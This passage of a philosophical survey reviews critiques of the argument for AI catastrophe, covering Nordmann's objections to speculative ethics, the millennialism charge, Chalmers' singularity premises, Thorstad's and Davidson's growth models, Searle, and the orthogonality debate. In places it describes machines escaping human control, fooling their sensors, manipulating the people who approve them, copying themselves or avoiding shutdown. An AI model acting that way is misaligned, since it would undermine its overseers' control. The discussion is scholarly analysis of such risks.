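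But Thorstad's skepticism also depends on a very small probability. Unless someone puts the chance of lasting safety below about one in two million, that possibility still contributes more than the 50 lives in the table's first row, and it is hard to see what evidence about the next ten million centuries could justify so low an estimate.

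## Objections to ethics based on speculation

Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how much a remote future is worth, but both think it makes sense to calculate it. Some philosophers of technology object to that starting point. They call moral debate about technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible "speculative ethics", and they think it misleads the public and wastes effort.

The dispute began over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. Promoters in the early 2000s talked of assembling almost anything molecule by molecule, prolonging life indefinitely and linking brains directly to computers. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the science was advancing faster than the ethics. Scholars responded, and by 2009 nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, according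 to *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Arie Rip, who studied science and technology policy at the University of Twente, thought most of this work was now too futuristic.

### The disappearing "if"

*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) objects to a shift in reasoning that can happen within a single sentence. A writer begins by saying that if some technology became possible, it would cause a problem. This can be true even if the technology never arrives. The writer then discusses the problem in detail and concludes that society must prepare for it. By then the writer has dropped the "if", although nobody has argued that the technology is likely, and readers feel that they have to deal with the problem now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

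Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. He accepted as perfectly legitimate the statement that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support the research whatever its chance of success. Nordmann wrote this version himself to show the pattern, but he also quoted the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating aging.

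Extrapolating from a trend can also hide the "if" in an argument. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralyzed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the patients were spelling by intense concentration, and that no existing trend led from there to a machine that could read thoughts. He was right about reading thoughts, but by 2023 implants that decode attempts to speak let paralyzed people produce roughly 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's guess was too early but not absurd.

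It is easy to make the same slide with AI, as in "If machines become more intelligent than people, they could take control, so we must make their goals safe now." Many skeptics would accept the conditional, but the instruction to act now follows only if such machines are likely enough, and early work useful enough, to justify the effort.

One way to check whether a writer is treating advanced AI as a possibility rather than a fact is to ask whether the advice would change with the probability. A writer who would recommend exactly the same thing if the chance of such machines this century were one in a million instead of one in two has ignored the uncertainty. Karnofsky's 2016 case for making AI a priority passes this test, because it would weaken if transformative AI came to look much less likely. A journalist would fail it by reporting Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which was conditional on such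 machines being built, as the plain chance of an AI catastrophe.

Nordmann's own example from AI was a 2006 essay by Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the possibility that intelligent machines will arrive within 50 years. Nordmann restated this as the claim that anything we can't be sure is impossible deserves to be taken seriously. He compared this reasoning to that of creationists who ask for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

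The restatement is a little unfair, since "could well be false" is a stronger claim than "is not certainly true". Still, the passage Nordmann quoted contains no evidence for the stronger claim. Progress since then makes Bostrom's advice look good, but it does not make the reasoning any better, because someone could have written the same sentence about machines that assemble any object molecule by molecule, which nobody has built.

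Nordmann objected to only some concerns about the future. He contrasted these debates with the one about global warming, in which people first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also accepted far-fetched thought experiments, as long as philosophers use them to learn about human values and don't mistake them for forecasts.

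His third complaint does not apply to AI. He argued that debates about radically enhanced humans are unintelligible because we cannot really imagine ourselves as something other than what we are. A person can understand what it would mean to lose control to a machine, or to die, without imagining being superintelligent.

### The singularity as a simple story

Nordmann (2008) applied the critique to the singularity in *Singular Simplicity*, accusing believers of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. The article appeared in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, in which Pinker and Hofstadter also expressed their doubts.

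Nordmann first denied that technological progress was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, plastics, antibiotics and most vaccines. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought he had witnessed far less, mainly the growth of computing. Believers in accelerating progress pointed to a chart of productivity that rises steeply after about 1750. He attributed that rise to capitalism, which depends on growth, and argued that economic growth is not the same as technological progress.

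He added that even if progress had accelerated, the singularity would only be an extrapolation. Moore's law had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Chipmakers also expected it to run into physical limits. Believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely and then applied it to biology and the study of the mind, where nobody had such a plan.

These are good objections to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's arguments, which rely on long curves of accelerating change. They have little force against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on a historical trend and could be right even if change has slowed since Nordmann's grandmother's time.

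Nordmann's most useful point for outside experts is that specialists are skeptical of extraordinary claims in their own field, but in a large collaboration they have to accept what colleagues in other fields tell them. Each wants to believe that the combined project will work, so nobody has much incentive to challenge it. The case for AI catastrophe may have the same problem. A philosopher may be confident about the orthogonality thesis but trust engineers about the speed of AI progress, while an engineer takes the philosophy on trust. Both may then be more confident in the whole argument than someone who had checked every step would be. Skeptics can make this mistake too, as Karnofsky did when he assumed that AI researchers had a good rebuttal.

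### Scarce attention

Nordmann and Rip argued for less speculation largely because ethicists' time is limited. They quoted the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought advanced nanotechnology merited consideration even as a remote possibility because it would be so disruptive. The editors thought raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this leaves out what the ethicists could have been doing instead.

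Critics of speculative ethics point to examples from medicine. While ethicists debated implants that would read people's thoughts, few nanoethicists discussed deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease. It sends electrical pulses into the brain and can also alter a patient's mood or even personality. Other ethicists worried that new tests would reveal diseases nobody could cure, although more measurements do not yield a diagnosis until researchers know what causes the disease. Remote monitoring was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, but ethicists had paid it relatively little attention.

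They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for an ethical debate about it. Discussing a technology's dangers makes it more believable that the technology will work. A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, which may suit a company that sells it. Readers therefore have reason to ask who is issuing the warning, but the warning can still be correct.

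In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work on whatever does the most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it is a present problem, though it often will be. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favor preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. Ignoring such outcomes is also a choice of priorities that needs defending. Roache added that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance when they most need it, before they have settled on a direction.

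Roache is right that the scarcity of attention doesn't by itself favor present problems. Attention should go where an extra hour helps most, which depends partly on how many people are already working on a problem. In 2008, there were more than 100 publications on nanoethics and only a handful of people studying AI catastrophe, so an ethicist might have contributed more by studying AI catastrophe. Whether talk of AI catastrophe actually draws attention away from other harms is an empirical question.

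Roache's rule is hard to apply, however. It requires some idea of how likely the outcome is and how much good the work would do, which nobody has in the most speculative cases. A person who instead guesses that the stakes are enormous faces the problem of Pascal's mugger again. Roache also set aside Nordmann's complaint that speculative writers make remote possibilities look probable, because she did not think it was a sufficient case against speculation. That is fair, but the complaint is still a reason to read such writers carefully.

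### When waiting is a mistake

Nordmann described the virtue of patience as one alternative to speculation, which means waiting until a technology presents a real problem. His example was nanoparticle toxicity, where a useful debate about risk began once scientists had something definite to study.

Waiting until a technology's effects are clear has a well-known drawback. In 1980 the scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, before they know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Brey (2012) drew a similar distinction between research and development. During basic research, people may not know what devices will result, so reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative".

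The harm from waiting depends on the kind of problem. Many of the questions that annoyed Nordmann were about how to live with a new technology, such as who should have access to life extension. Society could postpone most of these questions until the technology existed and lose little. Research on AI catastrophe is mostly about preventing an event, and if step 5 of the argument is right, nobody could learn from the first occurrence, so waiting would be much worse. But this reply depends on part of the argument for catastrophe being right. Someone who expects plenty of warning about dangerous machines, as many superforecasters did, can reasonably wait for it.

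### Exploring futures without predicting them

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who directs an institute for technology assessment, looked for a middle position. He agreed with Nordmann that speculation about enhanced humans cannot be applied ethics, because applied ethics tells people what to do and needs reasonably firm knowledge of the consequences. But he thought speculation was legitimate as what he called explorative philosophy. Philosophers can ask what a possible future would mean for our idea of a human being and examine what kind of knowledge supports claims about that future. Before people act on such a claim, they should know whether it rests on tested science, contestable assumptions, or almost nothing.

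Grunwald went further in a passage quoted in Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald*, writing that when forecasts diverge so widely that they give no guidance, we learn from them "exclusively something about us in the present". In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from zero to about 92%. That spread shows that the forecasters lack a shared method, but some may still have better reasons than others. They also disagreed about nearer questions that have since been resolved, such as when an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, and some forecasts were closer than others.

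In *Assessing Expectations* (2011), Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink tried to develop a procedure for this kind of sorting. They divided a promise about a new technology into three claims: that it will work, that people will use it as its designers expect, and that the result will be good. Their example was a chip that would let men test their fertility at home.

The chip counts sperm by detecting a change in electrical resistance as each cell passes under a pair of electrodes. Its developers publicly presented it as a step toward a reliable home test, but among themselves they did not consider it accurate enough to replace laboratory tests. Lucivero and colleagues therefore advised ethicists to visit the laboratory, where scientists have less need to impress anyone. To check the claim about use, an ethicist would ask gynecologists, nurses and patients how the device would fit into their routines,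 including how men would get the chip and how often they would have to repeat the test. Patients and doctors might also disagree about the claim that the result is good. Patients might value privacy and refuse further tests, while doctors might want to keep control of the diagnosis.

Lucivero and colleagues agreed with Nordmann and Rip that ethicists often accept promises too easily, but thought their call for "reality checks" was too simple, because nobody can yet compare a claim about the future with reality. People can only judge how plausible the claim is to those with relevant knowledge. Lucivero and colleagues also found that predictions could understate change. Developers exaggerate what a device will do but assume that people's values will stay the same, even though the contraceptive pill, for example, changed what many people thought about sex.

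Applying the procedure to AI catastrophe means asking a different expert about each question. AI researchers can judge whether very capable machines are feasible. Whether people would let such machines act without supervision is a question about companies and customers, and Karnofsky got it wrong in his forecast about tools. On the value question, nearly everyone thinks extinction is bad, but Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and people in different centuries might disagree about what counts as such a loss.

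The procedure has a serious limit, because what seems plausible depends on who is judging and when. An ethicist who consulted AI researchers at the time of the 2009 AAAI panel might have heard a different answer if they had asked again five years later.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation* (2022), Urueña revisited the dispute and concluded that Nordmann had defined anticipation too narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what will come. Planners also imagine several futures to question their assumptions, without claiming to know which will happen. Urueña still found Nordmann's warnings useful against the misuse of forecasts.

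### The charge of millennialism

Another criticism explains why people believe in a coming catastrophe and leaves aside whether it is feasible. The sociologist James Hughes made it at the 2008 Oxford conference and in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, his chapter in the book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute, co-edited that year. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, often with the help of a redeemer. Hughes found this pattern in Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Chinese peasant revolts, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism.

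Hughes distinguished versions of millennialism by what believers think people can do. Premillennialists expect terrible times before the redemption and think nobody can alter the schedule, so the most a believer can do is save souls. Hughes saw a secular parallel in classical Marxism, which holds that capitalism must make everyone miserable before the revolution. Postmillennialists believe that specific human achievements will bring about the perfect world. In his abstract for the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, Hughes listed excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism and messianism as the biases that go with such beliefs.

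Some talk about superintelligence resembles religious belief about the end of the world. Some people expect either doom or paradise and little in between. The Singularity Institute's early hope that a small group might build a safe superintelligence before anyone else is somewhat messianic. Glenn Zorpette, who introduced the *IEEE Spectrum* issue, repeated the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks".

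Hughes was not trying to dismiss the risks. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, noted that he was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to overcome human limits. His chapter begins by complaining that people too often wave such risks away as millennial hysteria. He wanted those who study catastrophes to recognize these biases in themselves so they could better judge real threats. In a talk at the same conference, Yudkowsky similarly urged his audience to treat the end of the world as an engineering problem and not as a wondrous tale, just as the people who reached the Moon had to see it as a goal.

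### What an origin story can show

Explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. William Napier's talk at the Oxford conference gives an example. The idea that objects from the sky might strike the Earth and cause catastrophe is probably older than Christianity. Scientists largely abandoned it in the 19th century, then revived it when astronomers in the 1970s found more and more small bodies on orbits that cross the Earth's. Telescope observations showed that the idea was correct despite its mythical past. Steve Rayner, who studied why people find prophecies of doom credible, included environmental warnings among his examples, along with medieval sects and Melanesian cargo cults. Resembling such prophecies cannot be enough to refute a warning, because that would refute climate science too.

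An origin story can, however, make people's belief in something weaker evidence that it is true. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and then learns that a group of intelligent people is convinced of it. If such a group would form 90% of the time when the danger is real, but only 30% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 14%. If Hughes's pattern is so common that a group would form 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. In that case the group's belief is no longer evidence, but the origin story gives no reason to go below 5%, and it has no bearing on the group's arguments.

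Skeptics who explain away the worriers' beliefs can have their own beliefs explained away too. People like to think that their lives will go on much as before, and AI companies have money at stake.

Critics sometimes add to the charge of speculation that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. This is a separate and better argument, because a long record of failure is a reason to demand strong evidence for the next prediction. The record is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. Most of the old prophecies also rested on scripture or revelation, so we can infer little from their failures about predictions based on how machines work.

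### When a possible future deserves work now

Nordmann suggested that a future deserves attention if it "underwrites" research that someone is funding now. Ethicists can then examine that research without deciding how far it will get. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a physicist's account of a meeting with him, he also called for historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and for an academy of scientists to report on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Even a very doubtful future can therefore justify research into whether its assumptions are true.

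Roache and Collingridge add a consideration that his criterion omits, which is whether people could correct their mistakes later. If two futures are equally uncertain, the one that would not allow correction deserves more work today. How much work it deserves still has to depend on the evidence that it is possible, or a hypothetical future is again being treated as fact.

In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Hannah Maslen proposes a rule that the Oxford Martin School also published: the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should remain. An imaginary device can teach people something about their values, but it can't support practical recommendations.

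By these standards, the AI catastrophe argument deserved some work in 2008, mostly on whether its steps were true. The Singularity Institute's plan for a theory of safe goals was harder to justify, because it tried to solve a practical problem for a machine whose design nobody knew. By late 2026, companies were paying for AI research in which AI systems did a growing share of the work. The idea that machines will help design better machines therefore meets Nordmann's criterion, but the claims that such machines will have bad goals and that people could not recover should still be treated as hypothetical.

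Maslen's rule still excludes some proposals, such as a detailed law against one imagined way for machines to seize power, which would depend on guesses about systems nobody has built. Requiring developers to test whether their models can copy themselves or avoid being shut down would not depend on such guesses, because testers can look for those abilities in existing models.

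## Philosophers' objections to the argument's premises

Nordmann complained about moral debate over machines that nobody had shown to be possible. Other philosophers examined each premise of the argument that such machines were coming. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, made this much easier in 2010 by setting the argument out in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He was the first leading philosopher to treat the subject at length.

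He distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

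Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence within centuries. His premises cover only the first two steps of the five-step argument. He discussed separately what a superintelligent machine would value.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives, since people might decide not to build such machines, or a machine might conclude that a more capable successor was not in its interest. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

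Chalmers thought motives were the most likely defeaters, though he was far from sure that there would be any. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed, in a discussion with him, that the government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop advanced AI first.

His main argument for the first premise was that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second premise needs a method of creating intelligence that people can keep improving. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't such a method, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Most software does improve with further work.

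The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations they are more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point.

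In a piece carried by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice. It also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". This version needs only some ability, such as programming, that lets its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science or warfare. This is an improvement, but advocates then have to show that the link exists, since a machine might become a superb programmer and still be poor at warfare.

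### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. By his count, four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and about seven rejected it. Sorted by profession, his lists show that none of the nine academic philosophers endorsed the claim outright, five were sympathetic, two were mildly skeptical and one rejected it. Of the eight AI researchers, three endorsed it, three were sympathetic and two rejected it.

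This is nearly the reverse of the skepticism the AAAI panel reported three years earlier, but it is little evidence of what either profession thinks, because most people who write about the singularity for a journal find it interesting, and one of the sympathetic philosophers was Bostrom.

Several skeptics named something they thought machines would lack. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed a body in a rich environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs these things, engineers can supply them by putting a machine in a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings.

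The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine able to compute what ordinary computers cannot. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human minds are ordinary computers in this sense, so are the minds of mice, yet Einstein was far more intelligent than a mouse. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of how intelligent an ordinary computer can be.

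Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were sympathetic to the conclusion, raised a different objection. Chalmers had argued that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Bostrom and Shulman replied that humans could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so human existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. The Earth's survival was weak evidence in the collider debate for a similar reason. Chalmers accepted that their objection weakened his evolutionary argument and relied on the argument from the brain instead.

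Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well. Chalmers calculated that IQ would rise by 90 points in 300 years at that rate, which might produce a population of geniuses, but nothing as far beyond a genius as a genius is beyond a mouse.

### Impossible, or only implausible?

Only a few philosophers still deny that human-level AI is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it is mathematically impossible. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown only that present mathematical techniques cannot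 do it. The objection also assumes that a machine has to copy the brain to match it, but airplanes fly without copying birds.

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, mocked both believers in a coming superintelligence and those who, like the philosopher John Searle, set out to prove that a thinking machine could not exist. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he put the case to a wider audience. He considers "true AI" logically possible but "utterly implausible", and thinks worrying about it distracts rich societies from evils such as famine and terrorism.

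Some of his reasons resemble Nordmann's. He granted that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He also said it is possible that an unknown relative has just died and left you $10 million, but that nobody should spend the money on that basis. He answered arguments from Moore's law with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey grew from 13 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, so on present trends turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years. Growth often starts out looking exponential and then flattens.

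Floridi's objections are good reasons not to infer catastrophe from a mere possibility or a growth curve. A journalist at The Next Web (2016) missed them when he replied that an event that has not happened yet may still happen, and then appealed to the unrelenting logic of Moore's law. Floridi had already conceded the possibility, and his turkey example addressed the appeal to Moore's law.

Floridi's own main reason for thinking superintelligence implausible was that "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it", largely because we understand so little about our own brains. This reason has become less convincing, since engineers have built systems that write software and prove theorems while still not understanding brains very well. In 2012, Chalmers correctly answered a similar objection from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander by arguing that machine learning can lead to intelligence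 without people having to understand their own. *Ultraintelligent Machines*, a later version of Floridi's essay that mentions OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, still presented Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to praise Hitler, as typical of AI "for any realistically foreseeable future".

Floridi can reply that today's systems are not intelligent at all, just as a dishwasher gets dishes cleaner than a person does without thinking better. But the risk of catastrophe depends on what machines can do, which this reply does not dispute. If they can outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", their lack of intelligence is not much of a safeguard.

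Floridi concluded that the real danger was people misusing their technology. He may be right that misuse is the larger danger, but showing that misuse is serious does not show how large the risk of AI catastrophe is.

### Thorstad on growth

In the 2012 symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller improvements approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already ruled out shrinking steps. This answered the logical objection but left open whether real machines would keep improving by steps of a fixed size. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on this question, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

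A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley showed why this matters with a parallel argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe it. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits the process. Good's argument therefore needs evidence that designing machines is different from teaching.

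Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, was willing to suppose that machines might come close to human intelligence, but he doubted that their improvement would then accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine becomes a thousand times more intelligent in just under 18 months and infinitely intelligent at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Such growth does occur but tends not to last. In 1960, researchers who had fitted a hyperbolic curve to human population growth forecast that the population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2026 it is a little over eight billion.

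Thorstad begins from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This settles less than he suggests, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed precisely about whether history makes such growth extraordinary for a machine that can redesign itself. His other reasons have more substance:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it yielded fewer than one, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort.
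- A single slow part can hold up the whole process. If engineers could make nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole would go only ten times faster. Factories and power plants take time to build.
- Physical limits close off easy routes. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

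The last point is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Neither side has a measure that everyone accepts, so calling growth "linear" or "exponential" means little until someone says what a unit of intelligence enables a machine to do.

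Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the case for sustained growth. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. He thought the difference in their ability was small. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not link intelligence to design ability.

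Bostrom had written the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (how hard further improvement is). If a machine does its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic. As evidence that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom cited the steady doubling of computer power under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort had risen 18-fold, which means recalcitrance rose. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

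### Answers to Thorstad

Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Davidson, who had also studied explosive economic growth, replied to the critics in *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini 2025). The paper separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. It also argues that evidence from machine learning makes even strong growth plausible.

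Davidson has reduced much of the dispute to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, the stock of computers stays the same, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, then each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling in each case takes 12 months.

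| r | Software improvement per doubling of total effort | Months taken by successive doublings of total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

Ideas become harder to find in all three rows. With a fixed team of human researchers, each doubling of total effort would take twice as long as the last, whatever the value of r. Progress speeds up in the last row because research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder therefore does not by itself rule out acceleration. The opponent has to show that r is below 1, and the advocate has to show that it is above 1 and would stay there for many doublings.

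The assumption that better software supplies proportionately more research is also open to doubt. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's announcement objected that running two copies of a system is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that if Ava, a talented engineer at a top lab, were duplicated, her copies would start with identical training but could learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would help but thought a company made up only of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory".

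Their disagreement affects the table. If twice as much software progress supplies only 1.5 times as much useful research, growth accelerates only if r is above about 1.7. It is also an open question how far a fixed supply of computers for experiments would hold researchers back.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes a middle position, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that rapid gains that matter for safety are credible. That seems the best reading of the present evidence. A machine could do a great deal of damage without being as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

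If Thorstad is right, the argument for catastrophe is harder to make but does not fail. He thinks its advocates would face three new burdens. They must explain how any machine could come to dominate when slow progress would give rivals time to catch up. They must show that less extraordinary abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. And if the danger is distant, they must explain why people should work on it now instead of leaving it to better-informed successors. Some writers have already rebuilt the argument without an intelligence explosion, much as Muehlhauser did in his reply to Karnofsky. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) notes that others object to treating the case as a single chain and instead map several separate paths to catastrophe. An objection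 to one path may not apply to the others.

### Searle on motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014 and objected that a computer cannot want anything. He had argued since 1980 that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. In his view, superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they could not rise up and kill us by themselves. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarizes Searle's view as being that people can misuse computers, as they can misuse nuclear reactions, but that computers have no will of their own.

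John Searle thought consciousness mattered only to the fear of a maliciously motivated machine, because a machine without consciousness could not have real malice. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what a machine does. Searle had granted most of this, writing that if a computer can fly airplanes and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious.

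But Russell's point in the Edge discussion, that badly specified goals are dangerous without any malice, applies to Searle's objection too. Suppose an airline tells an autopilot to minimize fuel consumption but doesn't mention that passengers need oxygen at high altitude. The passengers may die even though the autopilot has no ill will toward them. Hibbard adds other dangers that don't require malice. A machine might learn to fool its own sensors, or to change the people whose approval it was built to win. Competing companies and countries might also neglect precautions.

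Searle's objection is still useful as a warning about language. Words like "want" and "goal" suggest a whole human psychology, so when builders speak of a machine's goals, readers may assume it has lasting desires and a fear of death. People have to test a particular system to find out whether it pursues an aim steadily across different situations.

### "Intelligence" in two senses

Chalmers had left open a different objection to step 3. In the tradition of David Hume, reason helps people get what they want but doesn't determine what they want, so a machine could have any level of intelligence and any values. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes a being more rational, Chalmers wrote, an intelligence explosion would also bring a morality explosion. He leaned toward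 Hume but said he was not certain.

Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012–13 survey with Bostrom, developed a related objection with Michael Cannon in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Step 2, which says that machines will surpass people and escape their control, is plausible if "intelligence" means the general intelligence that made humans dominant over other animals. That kind of intelligence includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. Step 3, the orthogonality thesis, says that intelligence can serve any goal. This is plausible for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to a given end, but less plausible for a being that can reconsider its ends.

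If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. Step 3 is doubtful if both premises use the general sense, and step 2 is doubtful if both use the instrumental sense. Müller and Cannon still thought that instrumentally intelligent AI could do great damage through bad design or misuse.

The defender's best answer is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout, as Bostrom defined it from the start. Instrumental intelligence need not be narrow. A machine could be better than people at finding means to ends in engineering, finance, warfare and persuasion without evaluating whether its own goal is worthwhile. Losing a war to such a machine would be just as bad whether or not it had reflected on its goal.

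The ability to reflect might not help much either. When people give up a goal after thinking about it, they usually do so because of something else they care about, such as kindness or self-respect. A machine without such concerns could examine its goal, understand every argument against it, and be unmoved by any of them, just as many people understand ethics well and still behave badly.

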